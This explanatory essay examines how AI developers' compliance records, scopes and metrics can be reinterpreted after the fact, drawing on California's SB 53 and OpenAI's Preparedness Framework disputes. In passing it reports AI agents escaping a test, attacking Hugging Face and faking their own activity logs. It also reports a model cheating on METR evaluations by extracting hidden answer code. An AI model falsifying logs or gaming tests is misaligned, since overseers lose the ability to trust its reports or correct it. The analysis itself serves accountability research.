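# Retroactive reinterpretation of audit logs, scopes and metrics in AI governance

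## What it means to reinterpret a compliance record after the fact

Companies that build advanced AI systems face a growing number of rules about testing, monitoring and disclosure, and outsiders usually check compliance by reading the companies' records. A *compliance record* is everything that someone offers as evidence that a developer followed a rule, including logs, test results, reports and the definitions needed to read them. *Retroactive reinterpretation* means changing how people interpret a record, scope or metric after the events under judgment, or once someone knows the result. The entries in the record stay the same, but a failed test can become a pass, or an incident can drop out of the count.

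Reinterpreting a compliance record after the fact can be legitimate, because rules have gaps, definitions turn out to be vague, and a later reading is sometimes the better one. But a justified reading and a convenient one can rest on the same entries, which makes the record hard to judge.

### Why AI governance relies on evidence read afterwards

There is no settled standard for what makes an advanced AI model safe, and the technology changes faster than legislatures can write one. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench ineffective policies while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. One response is to let developers, who have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, and to give government bodies the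 power to check. California took this approach in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

This approach relies mostly on two kinds of document. A *safety framework*, which a developer publishes, states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. A *system card* is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. System cards are useful, but *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes them as curated, static summaries of a system at its release, which staff often compile by hand from internal notes and dashboards. A reader therefore sees one interpretation of the test results and may never see the results themselves.

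SB 53 makes the first of these documents a legal obligation. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for its most advanced models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines a large developer as a company with annual revenues above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

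The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

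These provisions make the interpretation of a developer's own words a legal matter. The statute lists topics that a framework must address, but the developer chooses the thresholds and tests, so the duty to comply requires only what the framework's wording requires. The good-faith exception covers statements about compliance, but the penalty section treats failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation. A company that honestly misread its own framework could therefore have a defence for its statements about compliance and still be liable for failing to comply.

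Arguments of this kind began within weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a disagreement between OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, about the wording of the company's framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covers a later dispute between them about risk assessments that the group says OpenAI promised and did not publish. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Similar questions can also reach a court under older laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General brought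 against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, and its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes.

### The parts of a compliance verdict

Judging whether a developer complied begins with a *log*, a time-ordered record of what a system or its operators did. An entry might show that at 14:02 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, tried to open a file it had no permission to open. Someone then has to decide whether this was an unauthorised action, a harmless error or a by-product of a test. A *log schema*, the document that explains what each field of an entry means, can settle much of this in advance if the developer wrote one.

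Reaching a verdict from the classified entries also requires a scope, a metric and a threshold. The *scope* is the set of systems, activities, periods and risks that a rule or audit covers, so it determines which entries are relevant. The *metric* is the rule for turning the relevant entries into a number, including what to count and what to divide by. The *threshold* is the value or description at which a duty begins or a developer fails a test. A *reading* is one complete way of getting from the record to a verdict, with a particular choice of scope, classification, metric and threshold.

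Security engineering protects the entries well. A log is *tamper-evident* if its design lets a reviewer detect later alteration or deletion, even if it cannot prevent them. But this protection covers only the first part of the verdict. Even if the entry about the 14:02 attempt is intact, a reviewer must still decide whether a blocked attempt counts as an unauthorised action and whether the rule applied to that agent.

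For this reason Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian argue for a fuller *audit trail*: logs kept together with the versions, approvals and definitions needed to reconstruct a decision. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To determine whether the chatbot stayed within its intended scope, the bank's reviewers need to know which version was running, which instructions and settings were active, and who had approved the release and any urgent fixes. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads, so reviewers may have an intact log of the conversation but lack what they need to judge it.

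The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* reaches a similar conclusion from the perspective of the *outside reviewer*, a person or body not employed by the developer that examines the developer's compliance record. In its example, a firm uses AI to rank customer complaints, including safety complaints, and a reviewer asks why one received a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record linking the input, the system's output, any human check and the final decision. The review then depends on "inference and narrative rather than evidence". Missing definitions have much the same effect as missing entries, because whoever explains the case later has to supply them after the outcome is known.

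### One log, several verdicts

Suppose a developer has promised to keep unauthorised actions to no more than 2% of its agent runs, where a run is one task from start to finish. Over three months it logs 1,000 runs, and 24 of them are flagged for an unauthorised action. Counting everything gives a rate of 2.4%, which breaks the promise. The table shows how changing one choice at a time affects that result.

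| Reading | Calculation | Rate | Result under a 2% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every run and every flag | 24 / 1,000 | 2.4% | Fail |
| Exclude 200 runs in a test environment, which hold 10 of the flags | 14 / 800 | 1.75% | Pass |
| Relabel 6 blocked attempts as non-events | 18 / 1,000 | 1.8% | Pass |
| Divide by 12,000 tool calls instead of runs | 24 / 12,000 | 0.2% | Pass |

Excluding test runs changes the scope. A reasonable argument for doing so is that an agent in a sealed test environment should not be able to harm anyone. However, 10 of the 200 test runs (5%) were flagged, so the exclusion removes the part of the record where the agents behaved worst. Those runs are informative if the promise was meant to track how agents behave.

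A developer can reclassify blocked attempts on the grounds that its safeguards worked and no unauthorised action took place. The objection is that the agent still attempted something forbidden, even though it failed. Whether the attempt counts as a breach depends on whether the promise concerned the agents' conduct or its consequences, which cannot be determined from the log.

Changing the denominator from runs to tool calls has the largest effect and the weakest justification. A tool call is a single use of a program, such as one search or one file edit, and these runs contain 12 calls on average. A 2% ceiling on runs permits 20 flagged runs, while a 2% ceiling on calls would permit 240 flagged calls, twelve times as many. The calculation also mixes units, because the 24 is a number of runs, and a single run may contain several unauthorised calls. A sound rate per call would divide the number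 of unauthorised calls by the total number of calls.

If the developer rounds to whole percentages, 2.4% becomes 2%, which does not exceed the ceiling. The developer can also combine choices. Excluding the test runs and relabelling the blocked attempts gives a rate between 1% (8/800) and 1.75% (14/800), depending on how many of the six blocked attempts took place in the test environment. A critic could use the same method against the developer by counting only the test environment and reporting a rate of 5%.

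The log is identical in every case, so a check for tampering would find nothing. Most of these choices would have been ordinary definitions if the developer had published them before the three months began.

### Falsification, correction and ambiguity

Falsification changes or invents the entries themselves. In the example, replacing five flagged entries with clean ones would leave 19 flags in 1,000 runs, or 1.9%. Both people and AI systems can falsify records. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Mission Local reported that investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Tamper-evident storage is meant to expose changes to stored entries, but it does not stop an agent from writing a false entry in the first place.

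An honest correction can produce the same figure. Suppose a fault in the logging software had flagged five runs in which nothing unauthorised happened. The true count would be 19 and the true rate 1.9%, with the scope, classification rule, metric and threshold unchanged. The developer should then issue a *restatement*, which is a corrected version of the earlier result published beside the original. SB 53 allows a developer that learns more about a reported incident to file an amended report. An *amendment* to a rule or definition, by contrast, is a dated change that applies from then on. A developer that decides blocked attempts should not count can amend its metric for the next three months, but the earlier result is still a failure.

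Some records have no settled meaning when they are written. If the promise referred to "agent runs" and its drafters never considered tests, someone has to decide later whether test runs count. The Hugging Face attack raised a similar question under California's SB 53, which requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

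Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with each of these conditions. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which may amount to deception. But they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and public reports in July did not show whether they had tried to hide their efforts. The attack took place during an evaluation, but the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skills in a controlled setting and did not include a planned attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena considered this condition arguably met. They thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy because the financial harm was limited and no one was injured. Careful readers could disagree about this case in good faith.

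The investigators' findings about faked logs, which bear directly on the question of deception, came out in late August, after that analysis. Changing one's view of the incident because of these findings would not be reinterpretation, since the facts had changed, not the rule.

### Where reinterpretation comes from

Self-interest is the most obvious source of reinterpretation. A developer that wrote the framework, holds the logs and wants to release a product has the motive and the opportunity to read the record leniently, and a possible penalty adds to the motive. Still, a favourable reading is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest developer will sometimes arrive at one too. Critics and officials also have interests, and after an alarming incident they may favour a broader reading than the text supports.

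Reinterpretation can also build up without anyone choosing it. An engineer marks one blocked attempt as "no action" because the filter caught it. Colleagues copy the label, and within months it is normal practice. The reported rate falls although the agents' behavior hasn't changed, and a chart of the year compares two different metrics under one name. Scopes can drift in the same way. In another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system approves an AI assistant to draft clinical notes in a limited adult primary care rollout, and its use later widens. When safety staff notice delayed follow-up of abnormal test results, they need to know how the settings changed over time and what approvals came with the expansion. Without those records, they are likely to judge earlier decisions by the assistant's present role.

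In other cases the rule never covered the event, but people notice only when they try to apply it. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, bodily injury or damage that the act defines as catastrophic. On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The office added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The harm-based categories, at least, had these limits from the start, though this may look like a retreat from the rule to someone who had assumed that an AI safety law would cover an autonomous attack on another company.

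Stretching those categories to cover the attack would itself be retroactive reinterpretation, even if many people welcomed the outcome. Arnold and Llerena instead propose changing the law so that the duty to report depends on whether an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failure of safety measures. They object to the present wording partly because a developer or official often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk without the information that a report is supposed to provide.

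## Why evidence is worth less when its meaning can be chosen later

A passed test is evidence of compliance only because a developer that broke the rule would probably have failed it. If developers can choose how to interpret their records after seeing the entries, more rule-breakers will pass, so outsiders learn less from a pass.

### The value of a pass

Suppose a single reading of the evidence usually gives the right verdict. A compliant developer passes with probability 0.95, and a non-compliant one with probability q = 0.05. The *likelihood ratio* of a pass is the first probability divided by the second, or 19. An outsider multiplies the prior odds of compliance by this ratio to get the odds after a pass. If compliance and non-compliance seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

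Suppose the developer can try k readings and report the most favourable. Assume for now that the readings are independent, so that failing under one doesn't change a developer's chance of passing under another. If a non-compliant developer passes under any one reading with probability q, it fails under all of them with probability (1 − q)^k, so it passes under at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.05 and ten readings, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A compliant developer with the same freedom passes almost every time, so the likelihood ratio drops to about 2.5.

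| Readings to choose from (k) | Chance that a non-compliant developer passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of compliance after a pass, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 10.2 | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 | 52% |

Readings of the same log are rarely independent. In the example of the 1,000 agent runs, excluding the test environment and relabelling blocked attempts may remove some of the same flags. If ten readings always agreed, the false-pass rate would stay at 5%. Most real cases probably fall between that and the 40% that independent readings would give. The rate can be higher still if each reading excuses a different group of violators, because the chances then add up, and ten readings at 5% each let half of the violators through.

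Freedom of interpretation mostly helps developers that are close to the threshold. A developer with 24 flagged runs in 1,000 narrowly exceeds a 2% ceiling, and several readings of the rule would bring it under. With 300 flagged runs, even dividing by all 12,000 tool calls would leave a rate of 2.5%.

### Why honest developers lose credibility too

Outsiders usually don't know how many readings a developer tried. Suppose that half of all developers commit to one reading and half pick the best of ten, with equal rates of compliance in both groups. An outsider who can't tell them apart has to average over the two groups. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 4.3, which raises an even prior to 81%. If the outsider knew that a developer had used only one reading, a pass would raise it to 95%. A compliant developer that commits to one reading therefore accepts a 5% risk of failing but gains no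 extra credibility when it passes.

Careful review of the final report may not help much. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different prior beliefs, each stated in a short paragraph. Every agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state tended to report opposing results, even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

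An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40, a majority of each human expert panel cleared 78% of the reports, although individual experts often disagreed. The reviewers may well have been right about the analyses they saw, but they saw only those the agent had selected. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that AI analysts reached different but defensible conclusions from identical data. Each run in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so staff time now does little to limit k.

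A reviewer with access to the underlying data can recover some of the missing information by running alternative analyses. Miao and colleagues propose doing this with an *m-value*, the probability that a defensible analysis, drawn from a stated range, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They applied it to results published by human research teams on the immigration question, and 13.5% of these fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. The m-value depends on which analyses the reviewer includes in the range, and people who see only a system card cannot calculate it.

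An explanation written after the event can be unusually persuasive. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses a theoretical setting in which people find an interpretation more convincing when it fits past data better, so someone who already knows the data can look for an interpretation that fits. Adding a rival interpreter does not necessarily solve the problem, because competition in the model pushes both sides towards close-fitting interpretations, and the audience tends to learn little from the data.

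### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Psychologists measured the effect of this kind of freedom before it became an issue in AI. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) generated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect for each of several scenarios. They then counted how often a researcher with some choice of analysis could find a significant result.

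Choosing between two related outcome measures, or their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Collecting ten more observations per group when the first test failed raised it to 7.7%. Being able to adjust for gender gave a rate of 11.7%, and being able to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four options found a false effect 60.7% of the time.

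Because the two outcome measures were moderately correlated, the three possible analyses produced only about as many false positives as two independent tests would. All four freedoms together produced about as many as 18 independent tests would. At that false-positive rate, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, even if the study would always detect a real effect.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to "show" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people younger. According to their birth dates, students who heard it were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a control song, a significant difference (p = 0.04). The short report, all of it true, mentioned 20 participants and an adjustment for their fathers' ages. The full account disclosed 34 participants, a third song, about a dozen other questions, and checks of the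 results after roughly every ten people. Without the adjustment, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

Simmons and colleagues asked authors to disclose the choices they made. They rejected the alternative of demanding stronger results from researchers who had more choices, because nobody can say which choices, or how many, contributed to a given finding, and because the correction would give researchers something else to choose. In their 2018 retrospective, *False-Positive Citations*, they particularly emphasized preregistration, the practice of recording the planned analysis in advance.

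Medicine already had a system of advance registration, and *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined whether researchers kept to it. The team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing the published outcomes with those the researchers had named before each trial started. All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, a guideline that allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

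The trials had named 97 primary and 818 secondary outcomes in advance. The published papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. The team wrote to the journals about each of these trials, and the journals published 23 of the 58 letters. Two journals rejected every letter they received.

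COMPare measured undeclared changes rather than dishonesty, and it did not establish how many of the changes made a treatment look better. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials where researchers had checked for this. COMPare still shows that a dated plan offers little protection if nobody compares it with the result. The comparison took one to seven hours per trial, and one journal suggested leaving it to interested readers.

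### How far the findings apply to AI compliance

Safety tests for AI models leave at least as much room for interpretation. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open-source models with every combination of five sets of harmful requests and five scoring methods. They generated each answer once and reused it for every scorer, so differences between scorers could not come from the models. For one set of requests, the share of unsafe answers was 97% under its own scorer, which treated almost any answer as unsafe, and about 12% under the strictest definition of harm. Without that set's own scorer, the range was still 12% to 45%.

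The models at the safe and unsafe ends of the ranking mostly stayed there whichever scoring method the researchers used. Models in the middle moved, and one finance model shifted by nine places. This fits the earlier point about narrow failures, since the choice of scorer matters most for models neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not study whether developers exploit this choice, but *One Model Many Scores* (2023) had already warned that someone could make a discriminatory model look fair just by changing the evaluation.

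Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between anonymous answers from two models, provides better evidence of actual selection. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the organisers let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of selection alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company could gain several places by keeping the luckier score. Some of the researchers had entered their own models on the leaderboard and had a stake in the dispute. Choosing among submissions differs from choosing among readings of one record, but the effect on the published score is similar.

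AI compliance is in some ways less vulnerable to later reinterpretation than psychology is. The text of a rule excludes many readings, and a developer covered by California's SB 53 risks a penalty for a materially misleading statement about compliance. A regulator can also demand an explanation, which a journal's readers can't. In other ways AI compliance is more vulnerable, because a safety framework may never have named the metric, whereas COMPare could count switched outcomes using the dated lists of planned outcomes in trial registries. Nobody knows the real values of q or k for AI developers, so the 40% in the calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of how many violators pass.

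### Taking thresholds seriously but not literally

Some close readers of safety frameworks already rely less on their exact wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. He praised the company for disclosing a lot that it could have kept private. But he noticed that its risk thresholds had changed, and that the one for novel biological weapons now considered only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. He wrote, "I take such documents seriously, but I no longer take such documents literally".

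Mowshowitz expects developers to depart from their thresholds in both directions. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous, he expects the company to act as if the model had crossed it.

In the calculation, leniency raises the chance that a dangerous model passes, and voluntary strictness lowers it. A developer with good judgement could therefore make better decisions than the literal rule would. Mowshowitz, one commentator, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, though this doesn't show how widely others share his view. But an outsider who trusts a pass for this reason is relying on the company's judgement, and the threshold adds little.

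He still wants companies to honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing should not count. He argues that developers in a hurry to release a model will find rationalisations, and that a commitment is supposed to hold in exactly those circumstances. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody could risk making them strict. But he would set a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending and the developer knows which interpretation it needs.

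### The case for flexibility

People who set thresholds for systems that do not exist yet are guessing, and they can guess badly. Editors at one of the journals in the COMPare study made the same point about medical trials. They wrote that advance specification is "not an altar at which to worship" and that, in their experience, the outcomes researchers choose in advance can be "suboptimal or wrong".

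Enforcing a mistaken threshold can also do harm. It can delay a harmless product or take safety staff away from more serious risks. Employees who think a rule is pointless may follow its wording but neglect its purpose, and if this happens often, they may lose patience with safety rules in general. Assessors will also feel pressure to find that a model has not crossed a line if admitting that it has would force the company into a long pause that its leaders think useless. Supporters of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy have made arguments like these.

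A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a standard rule can give an unreliable result for a new system. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model completes half of the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled human. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. If it had only applied the standard rule, it would have reported one precise figure that it did not trust.

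The calculation supports part of this case. Suppose the fixed reading is poor, so that 70% of compliant developers pass and so do 30% of non-compliant ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than a pass from a developer who can choose the best of ten good readings. Free choice among ten poor readings is worse still, because 97% of non-compliant developers would pass, and a pass would be almost no evidence of compliance. Flexibility improves the evidence when the developer uses it to find a more accurate reading, but outsiders can't easily distinguish that from a search for a favourable one.

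The balance also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant developers are judged by one of the good readings, fixed in advance, 5 compliant developers fail and 5 violators pass. If the reading can be chosen freely from ten, almost no compliant developer fails, but about 40 violators pass. Free choice therefore prevents 5 wrongful failures and adds 35 wrongful passes, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful failure does more than seven times as much harm as a wrongful pass. If only 10 of the 200 developers are violators, it prevents 9 or 10 wrongful failures and adds 3 or 4 wrongful passes. Many people would accept that for a minor reporting rule. It is much harder to accept for rules about catastrophic risk, where one wrongful pass could do far more harm than several delayed releases.

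A developer can still replace a bad threshold. If it tries one replacement and outsiders know that it had two chances, a pass still raises an even prior to 91%. If it publishes both results, and they show a fail under the old reading and a pass under an equally reliable new one, the two cancel out, because compliant and non-compliant developers are equally likely to produce that combination. Outsiders then have to judge the reasons for the change. If those reasons show that the old reading was worthless, and the developer tried no other replacements, the new pass deserves its full weight.

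## Writing a scope that holds after an incident

A developer often benefits most from reading a rule so that it doesn't cover a case at all, because then there is no test to pass. In 2026, OpenAI and its critics argued several times about what the company's safety commitments covered. Each time, OpenAI had published the disputed wording months earlier, but nobody had settled what it meant before a new model or an incident made the meaning matter.

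### One table, two readings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A table has separate columns for each threshold's definition, the harm that could follow and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the required safeguards include protection "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" that meets the company's High standard. These safeguards address the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, rather than the risk that a user misuses it.

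The neighbouring column, on harm, contains another condition that is not in the safeguards column. It describes models that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring or containment "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company monitored the model's internal use by reviewing activity afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards, so its compliance depended on whether the clause applied.

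OpenAI answered in a note in the same card that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High cybersecurity rating alone would trigger the safeguards. It said it had meant them to apply only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

The Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken its commitment. Nolan reported in February that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the documents and written that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

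The critics have a good textual argument. The disputed item already contains one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and the item above it applies only to external deployment. If the drafters had wanted long-range autonomy to be a condition too, they could have added it there.

OpenAI's reading also has some support. The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which suggests that each one addresses the risk beside it, and the only misalignment risk in that row involves long-range autonomy. A second table lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. This entry would add little for cybersecurity if a High cybersecurity rating already triggered the safeguards, although it would still matter for the other two categories.

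At least one outside reader noticed the problem before it affected any model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating but added the word "probably". A footnote explained that the safeguards might be required only if a model also had long-range autonomy. The post was critical of OpenAI, but its author wasn't arguing over a pending case. This is fairly strong evidence that the wording was ambiguous, though it doesn't show which meaning OpenAI intended.

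For a model with a High cybersecurity rating in large-scale internal use, the two readings compare as follows.

| Long-range autonomy | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Safeguards due | Safeguards due |
| Absent, according to reliable tests | Safeguards due, but the test results could help to satisfy the requirement | Safeguards not due |
| Unknown, because no reliable test exists | Safeguards due | Not stated in advance; OpenAI treated them as not due |

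The second row follows from the framework's appendix, which allows a developer to argue that a model is safe because it cannot act autonomously. If OpenAI had been able to show this for GPT-5.3-Codex, the two readings would have had similar practical results. But the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

The evidence in the card was mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult problems after tens of hours of work. OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy.

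OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in the two parts of the decision. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. Either approach can be defended, but the framework did not specify which one applied to autonomy.

Critics and OpenAI also disagree about whether the clarification was retroactive. OpenAI published it with the model and presented it as the original meaning, so it was not a response to a complaint. But it came almost ten months after the framework, when OpenAI already knew the model's rating and which reading it needed. The clause concerns internal use, which may have begun before the public release, and the card gives no start date. A drafting note dated April 2025 would have been much better evidence of what OpenAI originally meant.

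### The Critical threshold and the July incident

The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several AI safety experts thought the models in the July attack on Hugging Face met that threshold.

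A model can meet the definition of Critical in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading. He accepted that "of all severity levels" was disputable, because it might require a model to demonstrate the most serious kinds of exploit. The phrase could also mean that exploits of any severity count. The alternative about novel attacks does not mention severity, so a model could meet it even on the strictest reading of that phrase. A dispute over that alternative would probably be about whether the targets were "hardened", a term the framework does not define.

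OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. It said it was conducting a review with external advisers and would publish a technical report. OpenAI had a reasonable case for waiting, since one incident may not show what a model can do across "many" systems. But the commitment to halt development applies while the facts are still emerging, and the framework contains no rule for that period.

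The February dispute also resumed. Johnston argued that, because the models had reportedly operated on their own for days, OpenAI now owed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* places the incident in internal cybersecurity evaluations, which the company ran with reduced safeguards so that it could test the models fully. This exposed a different gap in the clause. It covers "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear whether an evaluation is a deployment or how much use makes one large-scale.

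On 18 August OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July incident and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

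Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This scope is easier to apply than the old clause because it is defined by an activity and a minimum capability, so nobody first has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Applying it still requires an agreed way to compare other models' capabilities with Sol's.

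OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rates Astra Critical and calls it the first model to receive that rating. It describes the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description leaves out "of all severity levels", the phrase that had caused so much doubt in July. It may be only a paraphrase for general readers, but if OpenAI used it as the actual test, the missing phrase made little difference.

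OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards by stage, with separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. This division can prevent arguments about whether a test is a deployment, provided every activity belongs to a stage.

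### Two frameworks and no tiers

In September the Midas Project complained about a different document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had published it in May to meet legal requirements, and had committed in it to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each category, OpenAI would assign a tier from one to three, which would determine the safeguards. Forlini found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

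OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the governance framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. On this view, the High and Critical ratings in the system cards might serve as the tiers. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

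The ratings don't convert easily into tiers. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A model could therefore pose a risk that falls under the governance framework but is too small for the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI meant one assessment to count for both, it needed to publish a table matching ratings to tiers.

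It also matters which document is legally binding, because a strict promise may appear in one that has no legal force. In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as binding under California law, but in July, after OpenAI had published the governance framework, she described the older document as voluntary. Gallagher says that Anthropic wrote a thinner document for legal compliance and kept more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy.

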